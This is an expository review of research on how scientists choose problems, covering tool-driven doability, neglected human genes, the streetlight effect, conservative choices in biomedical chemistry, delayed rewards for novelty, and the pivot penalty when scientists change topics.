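Several of the motives in these studies would lead a free scientist away from her own judgement of what matters. If she wants recognition, she has reason to choose what her colleagues already admire, as Bourdieu argued. If she wants a better job later, she may choose whatever publishes quickly. A love of challenge can also mislead her, because a problem can be hard and fascinating but not worth solving. One economic theory of when companies should take control assumes that scientists will accept less pay for freedom. According to Williams, the free scientists in its model may pick projects for interest or for prestige.

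In one of his measures, Stern counted a job as more science-oriented if it let a biologist continue her postdoctoral project. She might accept less pay for this because she has thought hard about the alternatives and believes the project is the most important work she could do. She might also accept less pay because she has spent three years on the project, knows the methods and is close to a paper, although the topic was originally her supervisor's idea. Her salary would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require seeing whether she dropped the project when a better problem came along.

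## Tools, materials and whether a problem looks doable

A scientist who stays with a project because she knows its methods may be choosing sensibly, since she is more likely to finish it. A problem's doability is how far it can be solved with the tools, materials, skills, money and time at hand, which is different from its importance. Learning what an obscure protein does might matter more than another study of a famous one, but most laboratories won't attempt it if nobody sells the chemicals they need.

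### How cancer researchers made problems doable

In a 1987 article on cancer research, the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that a problem becomes doable when scientists fit together the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders, employers and colleagues. She used this idea in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) to explain why so many researchers began studying oncogenes, normal genes that can change and cause cancer. She interviewed scientists and observed laboratories through 1986.

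Until the mid-1970s, scientists had no way to manipulate the DNA of complex organisms, so they couldn't test a theory of human cancer at the level of genes. In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from two species, and by 1977 they could copy and sequence genes.

Most laboratories still couldn't use these methods. Separating pieces of DNA by size in a centrifuge took great skill, or "golden hands", and few researchers tried it until companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which separates the pieces in a gel. By the early 1980s a laboratory could order enzymes by post and follow recipes from a manual. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for sequencing DNA, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything, and the student sequenced about 1,000 letters of it in seven months.

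Tumour virologists had working experiments and well-equipped laboratories, but the viral genes they studied caused cancer only in cell cultures and laboratory animals. During the 1970s, critics complained that this work had done little for human patients. Oncogene theory let the virologists apply much of what they knew to genes that people carry, which gave them a better answer to these critics.

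Funding then rose, with the NIH listing 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may come from relabeling older work, since the NIH had no category for oncogenes before 1983.

The researchers who promoted the theory also made it easier for others to work on. They gave away DNA probes, short pieces of DNA that find a particular gene, and one laboratory had a technician making and mailing them full time. Each probe was a tool for testing their theory rather than a rival one. So a problem can become doable because somebody wants others to study it, whether or not it is the most important problem. However, Fujimura studied only one case, and it was a success. It is hard to know how much the tools mattered compared with the theory's merits without also studying a theory that failed even though people promoted it just as hard.

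Sociologists who watched other laboratories saw local supplies influence much smaller choices. Knorr-Cetina's *New developments in science studies* reviewed six such studies, in fields from brain science to plant proteins. She thought their most consistent result was that scientists' choices depend on circumstances, such as which machine works, which chemicals are in stock, what a technician knows, or even a drought. She called this way of working opportunistic. Scientists could also be inconsistent about their reasons, as when one group began a project because it promised to save energy but never worried about what the chemicals cost.

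These observers studied only a handful of laboratories and mostly saw decisions within projects, such as whether to use a filter or a centrifuge. Knorr-Cetina concluded that nobody could predict such decisions from a list of the circumstances. But if some problems are easier than others almost everywhere, a pattern might still appear across thousands of laboratories as local accidents cancel out.

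### Why most human genes get little attention

Human genetics is a good test because scientists have a nearly complete list of the genes they could study. Aled Edwards, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2011 that researchers kept returning to proteins they had known before the human genome was sequenced. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), a preprint by the same team, gives figures for the 518 human protein kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84% of papers on the family up to 2002, when scientists published the full list. In 2009 the same 50 still accounted for 74%. The 300 least popular kinases shared 5%.

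The team then looked at nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists discovered about 30 of the 48 human receptors at roughly the same time in the mid-1990s. Drug companies considered them all promising and looked for chemicals that would activate or block each one, but found them for only some. By 2009 each of the 19 most-studied receptors had such a chemical, compared with 2 of the other 29. Chemicals that worked poorly in cells, or that researchers couldn't buy, didn't seem to increase research on a receptor.

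This is fairly close to a natural experiment. Because the companies searched across the whole family, chemistry probably strongly influenced which receptors got a tool. The number of papers on a receptor also tended to rise around the time its tool came out. But suppliers may have preferred to sell chemicals for receptors that were already attracting interest, and Isserlin and colleagues accept that they can't separate causation from correlation.

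*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) extended the question to nearly 13,000 genes. Its computer model used 430 properties of each gene, such as its length and how much RNA it produces in various tissues, to predict how many papers mentioned the gene. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A model using only 15 of the properties reached 0.61. Many of these 15 would have made a gene easier to study with older methods. For example, a protein that is abundant in many tissues is easier to detect than a rare one.

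However, some of the 15 properties, such as how badly cells or people tolerate damage to the gene, may also be signs that a gene is important and deserves attention. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the researchers added the number of papers on related genes in other species, but this partly means predicting a gene's popularity from the popularity of its relatives.

Past attention to a gene had lasting effects. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases hardly improved the model's predictions of NIH spending, and the links alone predicted spending much less well than the model did.

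Some of the original obstacles to studying neglected genes are gone. About 27% of genes had never been the main subject of a paper, but for 83% of these, Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help someone design an experiment. If difficulty were the only reason for the neglect, more scientists should have started working on these genes.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that these genes drop out between an experiment's results and the paper's title and abstract. Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, and 148 studies of gene activity had together flagged 18,295 genes. Only 161 of these appeared in the studies' titles and abstracts. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but the 161 were much better known than the rest. Scientists still wrote mostly about familiar genes,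 even though the new tools had shown them a wide range.

Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to get more citations than papers on popular ones, so fear of being ignored doesn't seem a good reason to avoid less popular genes. These citation counts leave out failed projects on obscure genes that never produced a paper. In studies that measured many genes at once, a gene's popularity made no clear difference to citations.

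The pattern appeared even with a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, written early in the pandemic, reports that researchers were neglecting human genes that large experiments had linked to the infection, unless those genes were already well studied. The paper couldn't show how important the neglected genes were, and researchers may have needed more time to follow up on them.

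### When knowing more leads to less exploration

Scientists may also stick to familiar genes because someone has already found a reasonably good one. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* how it can arise even if everyone is rational and the data are accurate.

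Suppose five scientists can choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone chooses once, sees the results, and then chooses again. Several people can work on the same project and each get its full value.

With no data, the scientists do best by spreading out across all five projects. A random project is worth 3.6 on average, so each scientist expects 3.6 from the first round. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15. In the second round everyone can switch to the best project, which is worth about 11.0 on average, so each scientist expects about 14.6 in total.

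Now suppose they learn at the start that one project is worth 6. A scientist who chooses it twice gets 12. If she alone tries an unknown project first, she expects 3.6 from it. Her second choice then gets her 15 if the unknown project turned out to be worth that much and 6 otherwise, so her expected total is 11.4. She therefore takes the known project, and so do the others. They get 12 each instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

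The data would raise the group's average to about 15.4 if one scientist took the known project and the other four each tried a different unknown one. But each scientist would rather leave exploring to somebody else, because an explorer bears the whole loss from a failed attempt and shares the benefit of a success with everyone.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden behind mountains. Showing them a medium-value gem at the start reduced their earnings by 5% and their chance of finding the best gem by 56%, compared with showing nothing. Showing them a low-value gem had no clear effect. The harm was smaller when a mountain became worthless if too many people chose it, and it disappeared when only one person could profit from each mountain.

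They then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed this lead, and scientists did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

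Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough later than those with only weak leads. Genes shared with mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to test them first whether or not they matter for a particular disease. The economists used this to check whether the relationship was causal, and the result held up. One weakness is that their measure of a gene's value depends partly on how many sources support its link to the disease. A gene that nobody studies can't score well, so some of the missing breakthroughs may be important genes that little has been written about.

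### When a tool suddenly becomes cheap

Tools and interest usually grow together, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Microsoft's Kinect is a useful exception because it wasn't made for researchers and they hadn't expected it. It was a motion-sensing accessory for a games console, but hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers. This gave researchers a cheap device that automated much of the work of tracking moving bodies.

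Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used the arrival of Microsoft's Kinect as a natural experiment in computer science and electrical engineering. They found that it led researchers to produce more work and to pursue more varied ideas, further from their earlier research. This is better evidence than the nuclear receptor example that tools can change what scientists study, although people who write software can probably change direction more easily than people who run animal laboratories.

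A tool that broadens each person's work could still narrow the field if it draws everyone toward the same problems. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. It identified about 311,000 of them as using AI, from older machine learning methods to recent language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

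The researchers measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference to it.

The 4.63% difference is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. It therefore doesn't show that AI has shrunk science by 4.63%. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because they describe similar methods. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect, although AI users kept their advantage in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers.

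*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, depending on how the scientists used it. These novel papers could still closely resemble one another, for example if ten teams each applied AI to protein structures for the first time.

Some newer AI systems generate and refine hypotheses, and one, The AI Scientist, also runs experiments and writes papers. Such systems could make many neglected problems doable, but if most scientists use the same few, those scientists may get similar suggestions. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a hint of this. AI agents choosing papers to read covered 90 of 114 when they chose independently and 73 when they could see earlier agents' choices. Choosing what to read is much easier than choosing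 what to study, so this is weak evidence about research problems.

### When choosing the doable is good judgement

Suppose a scientist has a 2% chance of solving a problem whose solution would be worth 100, and a 50% chance of solving one whose solution would be worth 20. On average she will achieve five times as much by choosing the second, so preferring the doable problem is good research taste.

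If a new tool raises her chance of solving the first problem to 20%, that problem becomes the better choice. If she still dismisses it as hopeless, or has come to think it unimportant because she never worked on it, her judgement is out of date. So one way to tell good judgement from bias is to see what scientists do after a problem becomes easier.

By this test the evidence is mixed. Work on nuclear receptors and the Kinect suggests that many researchers had avoided certain problems for practical reasons, since they took them up once they had the tools. The neglect of some genes looks more like habit, especially when scientists had evidence for a gene in their own results but wrote about a better-known one. But such evidence is only a start. Edwards told Akst, in *The protein bias*, that studying a new protein can still mean making an antibody and a modified cell first, and that reviewers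 will probably ask for more work than they would on a familiar protein. A scientist with three years of funding might reasonably decide against studying one.

Even if every scientist judges her own chances correctly, scientists as a group may neglect problems worth solving. Suppose a tool would take one laboratory a year to make and save fifty others a month each. The tool would save far more time than it took to make, but a laboratory that counts only its own time has no reason to make it. Edwards pointed out that it is also hard to argue for a grant to make a tool for studying a protein, because scientists usually justify a project by the protein's importance, which they can't find out without the tool.

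## Why most published work extends what is already known

If scientists prefer problems that look doable, most of what they publish should stay close to earlier work. Foster and colleagues measured how close it stays in biomedical chemistry and asked whether scientists would gain by moving further away. To answer that question, they had to guess how often projects fail, because publication records don't show it.

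### Repeats, new links and jumps

Their network links two chemicals if the same article has dealt with both. Each pair of chemicals in a later article is a new link, a repeat or a jump. A new link joins two chemicals that scientists had studied before but never together, as in the 2007 article on kainic acid and the protein fragment. A repeat is a pair that an earlier article had linked, so a 2009 test of the same fragment against kainic acid would have counted as one. A jump involves a chemical that had never appeared in the records, as it would if a team had designed its own compound to protect the cells.

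In the 2013 preprint, 85.8% of the links from 1983 to 2008 were repeats, 12.4% were new links and 1.8% were jumps. These are shares of links, not papers, and one article can contain many links. If an article deals with six chemicals, five already linked to each other and one that nobody has studied before, ten of its 15 pairs are repeats and five are jumps. Two thirds of its links are repeats, even though the new chemical may be the main subject of the article. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do "repeat" research than studies that create new links, but a count of links can't show how likely scientists are to do each kind of study.

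The mix barely changed over those 25 years, although the number of chemicals in the records grew roughly tenfold. In 1983 there were 22 unexplored pairs of chemicals for every pair that scientists had linked, and by 2008 there were 188. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were concentrating more and more on familiar ground. They estimated this with a model in which an imaginary scientist picks links at random but gives some kinds more weight than others. In this model,

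P(repeat) / P(new) = (ρ × R) / (ν × N),

where R is the number of links scientists have already made, counting every repetition, and N is the number of unexplored pairs of known chemicals. The weights on repeats and new links are ρ and ν. Suppose scientists publish seven repeats for every new link, and N is ten times R. The imaginary scientist must then give a repeat 70 times as much weight as an unexplored pair. If N grows to a hundred times R and the published mix stays the same, the figure rises to 700.

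So the growing preference for repeats follows automatically from a stable mix and a growing number of pairs. It is a sign of caution only if the number of worthwhile pairs also grew. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of chemicals: 1,000 chemicals form about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. Most of these pairs probably have no interesting relationship. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists are missing opportunities even if they can safely dismiss the great majority of pairs without an experiment. That may be right, but they didn't measure how many unexplored pairs were worthwhile.

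*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found a similar pattern in facts about compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists connected only a small share of the known facts with one another, and that share changed little over time. The paper suggests that scientists may have lacked resources or interest, or that many combinations led to negative results.

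### What failed projects could explain

Negative results could account for part of the imbalance between repeats and novel links. For simplicity, we can treat each link as a separate project. If scientists attempted as many novel links as repeats, repeats would have to be six times as likely to be published to produce the published ratio. If repeats were only twice as likely to be published, about a quarter of all attempts would be novel, compared with 14% of published links. Scientists would then be trying new things more often than their published work shows, but most of their work would still be repetition.

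Unpublished failures also make gaps in the literature look more promising than they are. Wang and Barabási (2021) point out in *The Science of Science* that earlier scientists may have explored many of these gaps, found nothing they could interpret, and never reported the attempt.

Repetition is also common in clinical trials, which are a useful check because, as Wang and Barabási note, researchers have to publish the results whatever the outcome. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) reports that over 96% of recorded trials focused on previously tested drug targets. Together, the tested drugs targeted only 12% of the human interactome, the network of interacting proteins in human cells. In the paper's model, fitted to these data, researchers test an average of 21 new targets a year, while 17% of all drugs target a single protein.

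Missing failures are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But trials come late in drug development, and companies may have given up on many new targets before then. They also have a good reason to return to a target that has already led to a working drug.

### Whether novelty pays

When one kind of link was ten times less common than another, papers that made it received 2.26 more citations on average. Their citation counts also varied more, so a scientist who tried something unusual had a better chance of a big success but also a bigger risk of being ignored.

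To find out whether the gamble is worthwhile, Foster and colleagues classified whole papers by their most novel content. A paper with at least one new chemical was a jump, a paper with a new link but no new chemical was new, and the rest were repeats. Repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. A project that never leads to a paper gets no citations, so

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published.

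A scientist can expect at least as many citations from a new project as from a repeat project if the new project's chance of publication is at least 76% of the repeat project's (8.38/11.00). For a jump, the threshold is 65% (8.38/12.90). If 80% of repeat projects lead to a paper, a scientist can expect 6.7 citations from starting one. To match that, a new project would have to lead to a paper 61% of the time, and a jump 52%.

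Foster and colleagues doubt that novel projects succeed that often, and conclude that a scientist who only wants citations should stick to repeats. The averages come from the preprint. According to UChicago Medicine, the version published in 2015 also concludes that the extra rewards of novel projects don't make up for the extra risk.

The thresholds are simple arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on success rates that Foster and colleagues couldn't observe and on what a scientist can salvage from a failure. If half of new projects succeed and another quarter fail but yield data for an ordinary repeat paper, she can expect 7.6 citations from a new project (5.5 from successes and 2.1 from salvaged papers), compared with 6.7 from a repeat project. But novel work may take longer. If she could finish two repeat projects in the time one new project takes, she could expect 13.4 citations from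 them. Without data on salvaged papers and project length, it is hard to know which choice is better for her career.

### Recognition that comes late

The citation counts also cover only the first three years after publication, which may be too short for novel work. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it was the first to cite a particular combination of journals, and their score took into account how difficult the combination was to make. This kind of novelty is different from a new pair of chemicals or a departure from the author's own earlier work. By this measure, 11% of papers were novel, according to the NBER's summary of the research, *Bias against Novelty in Science*.

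Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers were a gamble. Their citations were 15% more dispersed than those of other papers, and their odds of becoming a "big hit", a paper among the most cited 1% in its field and year, were 40% higher. If a comparable ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, a highly novel paper has about a 1.4% chance. The odds that other big hits would cite a highly novel paper were also 26% higher than for ordinary papers with the same number of citations.

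But the rewards often came late. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) explains that moderately novel papers were clearly more likely to be among the most cited only when the researchers counted citations for at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with Impact Factors 18% lower, meaning that articles in those journals are usually cited less. Wang and colleagues found that the additional citations came from outside the paper's own field. A scientist's closest colleagues, who are likely to review her grants and decide on her promotion, may therefore be slow to notice that her novel work was important.

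If novel links between chemicals are also slow to attract attention, a three-year count understates the citations they eventually receive. Suppose new papers ended up with twice as many citations as repeat papers. A new project would then need only half the repeat project's chance of success to earn as many citations on average. But the later citations would come too late to help a young scientist whose contract ends in three years, so the three-year count may be close to the reward that matters for her next job but a poor measure of the work's value.

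### Why anyone takes the risk

If novel projects fail as often as Foster and colleagues suppose, scientists take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. To explain this, the researchers looked at 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and 241,176 articles that the winners published in the thirty years before their awards. The winners' articles contained a larger share of jumps and of new links within clusters. Clusters are groups of chemicals that often appear together, and they correspond roughly to subfields. The most cited articles showed the same pattern. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists occasionally gamble on a novel project in the hope of extraordinary success.

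This is possible, but prize committees look for original discoveries, so the winners' work would be more novel than average even if nobody chose projects with a prize in mind. The preprint also doesn't establish whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are simply luckier. If novel projects fail less often than the researchers think, the puzzle disappears, because scientists who take risks could just be earning more citations.

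Scientists may also gamble because they enjoy a challenge or because an ordinary record won't get them a job. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) reports that the evolutionary biologist Carl Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one told him that the academic job market was so hard that he was willing to gamble "quite aggressively". Suppose departments hire only people who have written a paper with more than 50 citations. A student who expects eight citations for each safe paper has almost no chance of getting a job by writing only safe papers. A riskier project may be her best option even if it lowers her average. Average citations, which Foster and colleagues used in their calculation, would then be the wrong guide to what a rational scientist should do.

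### How efficiently scientists search

Scientists could all make choices that are good for their careers while science as a whole learns more slowly than it could. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) examined this possibility in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They used more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, covering over 30,000 molecules, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*.

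Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* describes a study in which researchers treated science as the gradual uncovering of a hidden map of links between molecules. A search strategy is a rule for choosing which pair of molecules to test next. The researchers described each strategy with five numbers, one of which measured how strongly it favours molecules that already have many links. A strategy is more efficient if it needs fewer experiments to find a given share of the map. The team tried thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and compared them with the one that best matched what scientists had done.

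Scientists mostly stayed close to important molecules that already had many links, and they did so more as their fields matured. The more efficient strategies instead shifted toward riskier experiments on more distant pairs of molecules. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in a new field, where many experiments reveal something, but becomes expensive once the field is well established.

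Wang and Barabási report that the best strategy for finding half of the map was nearly ten times as efficient as testing pairs at random. Scientists don't test pairs at random, so this doesn't mean they could make discoveries ten times faster.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to scientists. The map consisted of links that scientists had found by the end of the period, so the researchers could pick the best strategy with hindsight. A scientist in 1985 couldn't have known which distant pairs would prove related. Every link also counted equally, whether it led to a drug or to nothing. Ball gives the example of working out how a known drug acts, which can be very useful without adding any link. Retesting an old link can be useful too, since it may reveal that the first result was wrong.

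The drift toward familiar molecules may still be a bad sign. James Evans, who co-wrote both studies, told Inside Science (*Is Science Getting Less Risky?*, 2015) that he would have expected the opposite. Once scientists have done the most important experiments in one area, further experiments there should yield less and less, which should push scientists into other areas. This argument doesn't require comparison with a perfect strategy, but it does assume that returns fall faster near the familiar molecules than elsewhere. Some molecules may be so central to disease that they go on yielding useful results for decades.

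The two studies also differ somewhat on which kinds of risk-taking succeed. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that prize winners were more likely than other scientists to connect previously separate parts of the network. In the earlier preprint, winners of the most elite prizes stood out for jumps and for new links inside existing clusters. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link inside a cluster attracts the attention of an established community. Novelty may be rewarded most when enough people can already appreciate it, but neither study tested this.

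### Caution as a sensible response

In 2003 Brandon Ogbunu, now an evolutionary biologist at Yale, was choosing a graduate school. A prospective adviser told him to study one family of viruses, move on to a related family and then apply for a grant to start a laboratory. Musser writes that Ogbunu was disappointed by the plan's lack of risk but later decided the advice was good for a broken system of incentives.

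Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross theorize that scientists choose projects that will leave them with something to show, because they depend on other scientists' opinions of their output, and even a forgiving colleague will prefer a finished paper to an account of a failed risk. Evans also blames the funding of individual projects, because a scientist with money for only one project can't balance a risky one against several safe ones.

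But the adviser's plan might have been sound even if nobody had been judging Ogbunu. A virologist who knows one family of viruses already has methods and knowledge that will help with a related one. Daniele Fanelli, who studied scientific research itself at Stanford, raised a similar objection to the work by Rzhetsky and colleagues, telling Inside Science that an observational study can't establish whether scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy or because that choice is rational in its scientific context. His Stanford colleague John Ioannidis added that gradual progress and better synthesis may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation, though he thought that NIH review panels rarely let truly innovative proposals through.

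Fanelli's objection is strongest for the pattern across all possible chemical links, since nobody knows how many of those links are worth testing. It is weaker where there is independent evidence that a neglected problem is promising, as with the neglected human genes that Stoeger and colleagues identified as highly promising. Even then, a scientist who would have to make new tools first might reasonably avoid those genes.

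Scientists can make very different choices when a failed idea wastes little time or money, as in theoretical physics. On 15 December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced signs of a possible new particle. According to Nautilus, physicists had posted 123 papers citing one team's report by the end of the year, although most such signals disappear under further scrutiny. Many theorists need little more than a pencil and a laptop, whereas a biologist may spend years and a large grant on an idea that fails.

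Both explanations predict that physicists will speculate more, because a failure that uses few resources does less harm both to a scientist's career and to science. This contrast therefore doesn't settle the argument. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to change how scientists are paid or judged without changing how hard the problems are.

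## Staying with a topic, switching and specializing

A scientist who takes few risks in any one paper can still move far from her original topic through a series of small changes in the same direction. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) summarises the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's 1978 argument about such gradual changes. A scientist who stays with a problem can keep using the skills, resources and contacts built up around it. But scientists usually work on several problems at once, so they can change direction without giving all of this up. They can add a problem (which Gieryn called accretion), replace one with another, or drop one and keep the rest. A virologist who replaces one of her four original projects every three years would have an entirely new set after twelve years, but would keep three existing projects at each change.

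Horlings and Gurney (2012), in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, found something similar in the publications of 43 condensed matter physicists, who typically ran several lines of research in parallel. Their doctoral topics were often unrelated to their later work. As postdocs they tried various problems and abandoned those that yielded little, and as professors they settled into a more stable set. This is compatible with Xing and colleagues' finding that few mentees work only on topics their mentor never published on, because a physicist can drop her thesis problem and still choose the next one from her adviser's many topics.

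### How far scientists move over a career

*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) used the topic labels in the American Physical Society's journals to compare each physicist's first eight papers with their last eight. The difference was scored from 0 (the same topics in the same proportions) to 1 (no topics in common). Most physicists had low scores, and the share of physicists fell exponentially as the score rose. Very few changed topics completely.

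How rare switching looks depends on how broadly one defines a topic. Gautheron describes a study by Aleta and colleagues, who used the same physics journals and found that most physicists had gradually moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area. Gieryn had warned that in such research "empirical findings will in part reflect the defined scope of problem areas".

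Jia and colleagues reproduced their result with a model that assumes nothing about what physicists want. In the model, a scientist walks along a beach, stepping left or right with equal probability. Some spots have piles of shells, most of them small and a few large. Each pile represents a topic, and neighbouring piles represent similar topics. Whenever she reaches a pile, she picks up one shell, which stands for a paper. Steps to the left and right tend to cancel out, so she keeps returning to the same piles and rarely ends her career far from where she began. The simulated careers had roughly the same spread of scores as the real ones.

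Large changes could therefore be rare even if nobody was trying to avoid them. But the walker can only move to the next spot on the beach, and the model doesn't explain why scientists should be limited in the same way. One likely reason is the effort of learning a new topic. Gautheron followed 2,094 high-energy physicists through a period when the Large Hadron Collider found nothing that existing theory hadn't predicted, while astrophysics offered new opportunities. He compared their papers from 2000 to 2009 with those from 2015 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning influenced which topics they moved to. Physicists whose collaborators had more varied knowledge changed topics more. He included only people who kept publishing in the field, so anyone who responded by leaving is missing.

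### Switching back and forth

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references and counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers belonged to different topics. Physicists who started later in the twentieth century switched more often than those who started earlier, but worked on about the same number of topics.

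Physicists increasingly alternate between topics, so the rise in switching doesn't mean that they are more willing to leave a topic for good. A physicist who writes three papers on magnets and then three on superconductors switches once, while one who alternates between the two switches five times.

The most productive physicists switched topics less than average during about the first twelve years of their careers, and more than average after that. Zeng and colleagues conclude that funders should encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics, but a correlation is weak evidence for that advice. As they acknowledge, a young physicist may switch because her topic is dull or too hard to make progress on, in which case switching isn't the cause of her low productivity. An older one may switch often because she has students working on several topics, which also allows her to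 publish more. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far scientists move and what happens to the resulting papers. Their measure, pivot size, compares the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author cited over the previous three years:

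pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (‖p‖ × ‖n‖).

Here p lists the share of the author's past citations that went to each journal, and n does the same for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the lists have no journal in common.

Suppose 60% of an author's past citations went to journal A and 40% to journal B, while 20% of the citations in her new paper go to A and 80% to journal C. In the order A, B, C, the lists are p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and n = (0.2, 0, 0.8). Only A appears in both, so p · n is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The lengths of the lists are √0.52 ≈ 0.72 and √0.68 ≈ 0.82. The similarity is 0.12 / (0.72 × 0.82), or about 0.20, and the pivot size is about 0.80. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the pivot sizes of its authors.

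The study measured pivots in 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This fall in impact, called the pivot penalty, appeared in over 90% of fields, among younger and older scientists, and in small and large teams.

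Research that makes a large pivot is also less likely to be published. Hill and colleagues tracked 1.07 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest did. If the same was true of papers in general, including unpublished attempts would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. That estimate still leaves out projects that never became preprints.

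However, much of the gap comes from differences between people. When Hill and colleagues compared each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers, the gap was much smaller. Suppose, for example, that 10% of Clara's papers with small pivots are hits and 9% of those with large pivots, while David's rates are 2% and 1%. Clara writes 90 papers with small pivots and 10 with large ones, and David does the reverse. Taken together, 9.2% of their small-pivot papers are hits but only 1.8% of their large-pivot papers, although each scientist's own rates differ by just one percentage point.

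For a scientist deciding whether to move, comparing papers by the same person is a better guide than comparing papers across all scientists. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new field is associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of writing a hit, but they derived this from the relationship across all papers, so it probably overstates what a given scientist would lose. Even comparing one person's papers can mislead, because scientists may leave a topic when it has stopped producing results. Their first papers elsewhere might do worse than their old ones but better than anything they would have written by staying.

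### Retractions and COVID-19

To get around this problem, Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had a reason to change topics because a paper they were building on had been retracted. They identified 18,505 scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least twice but had not written it, and compared them with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had cited the retracted paper made larger pivots than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell.

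This is the best evidence that pivoting itself lowers impact, but a retraction could also harm these scientists in other ways. Their own earlier results may look doubtful, and colleagues may lose interest in the area. They also had to switch topics at a time they didn't choose, perhaps without a good new problem to work on. A scientist who switches because she has found a better problem might do much better.

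The pandemic drew scientists to an obviously important problem. Hill and colleagues examined about 95,500 COVID-19 papers from 2020. These were too recent to have collected many citations, so the researchers scored each paper by how often its journal's past articles had become hits. Papers that departed further from a scientist's previous work still did worse overall, but this pattern appeared in only about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers that year. Strong demand for a topic may offset some of a newcomer's disadvantages, although estimates are also less reliable for fields with few COVID-19 papers.

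### New to the field or new to the author

The pivot penalty need not conflict with the extra citations that Foster and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, found for novel papers, because a paper can be new to its field and still be close to its author's earlier work. If a laboratory that has studied nerve cells for twenty years is the first to test a protein fragment against kainic acid, its paper is novel and its pivot is small. If a plant biologist does the same experiment first, her paper is just as novel but her pivot is large. If she only repeats an old experiment on nerve cells, her pivot is still large but her paper isn't novel.

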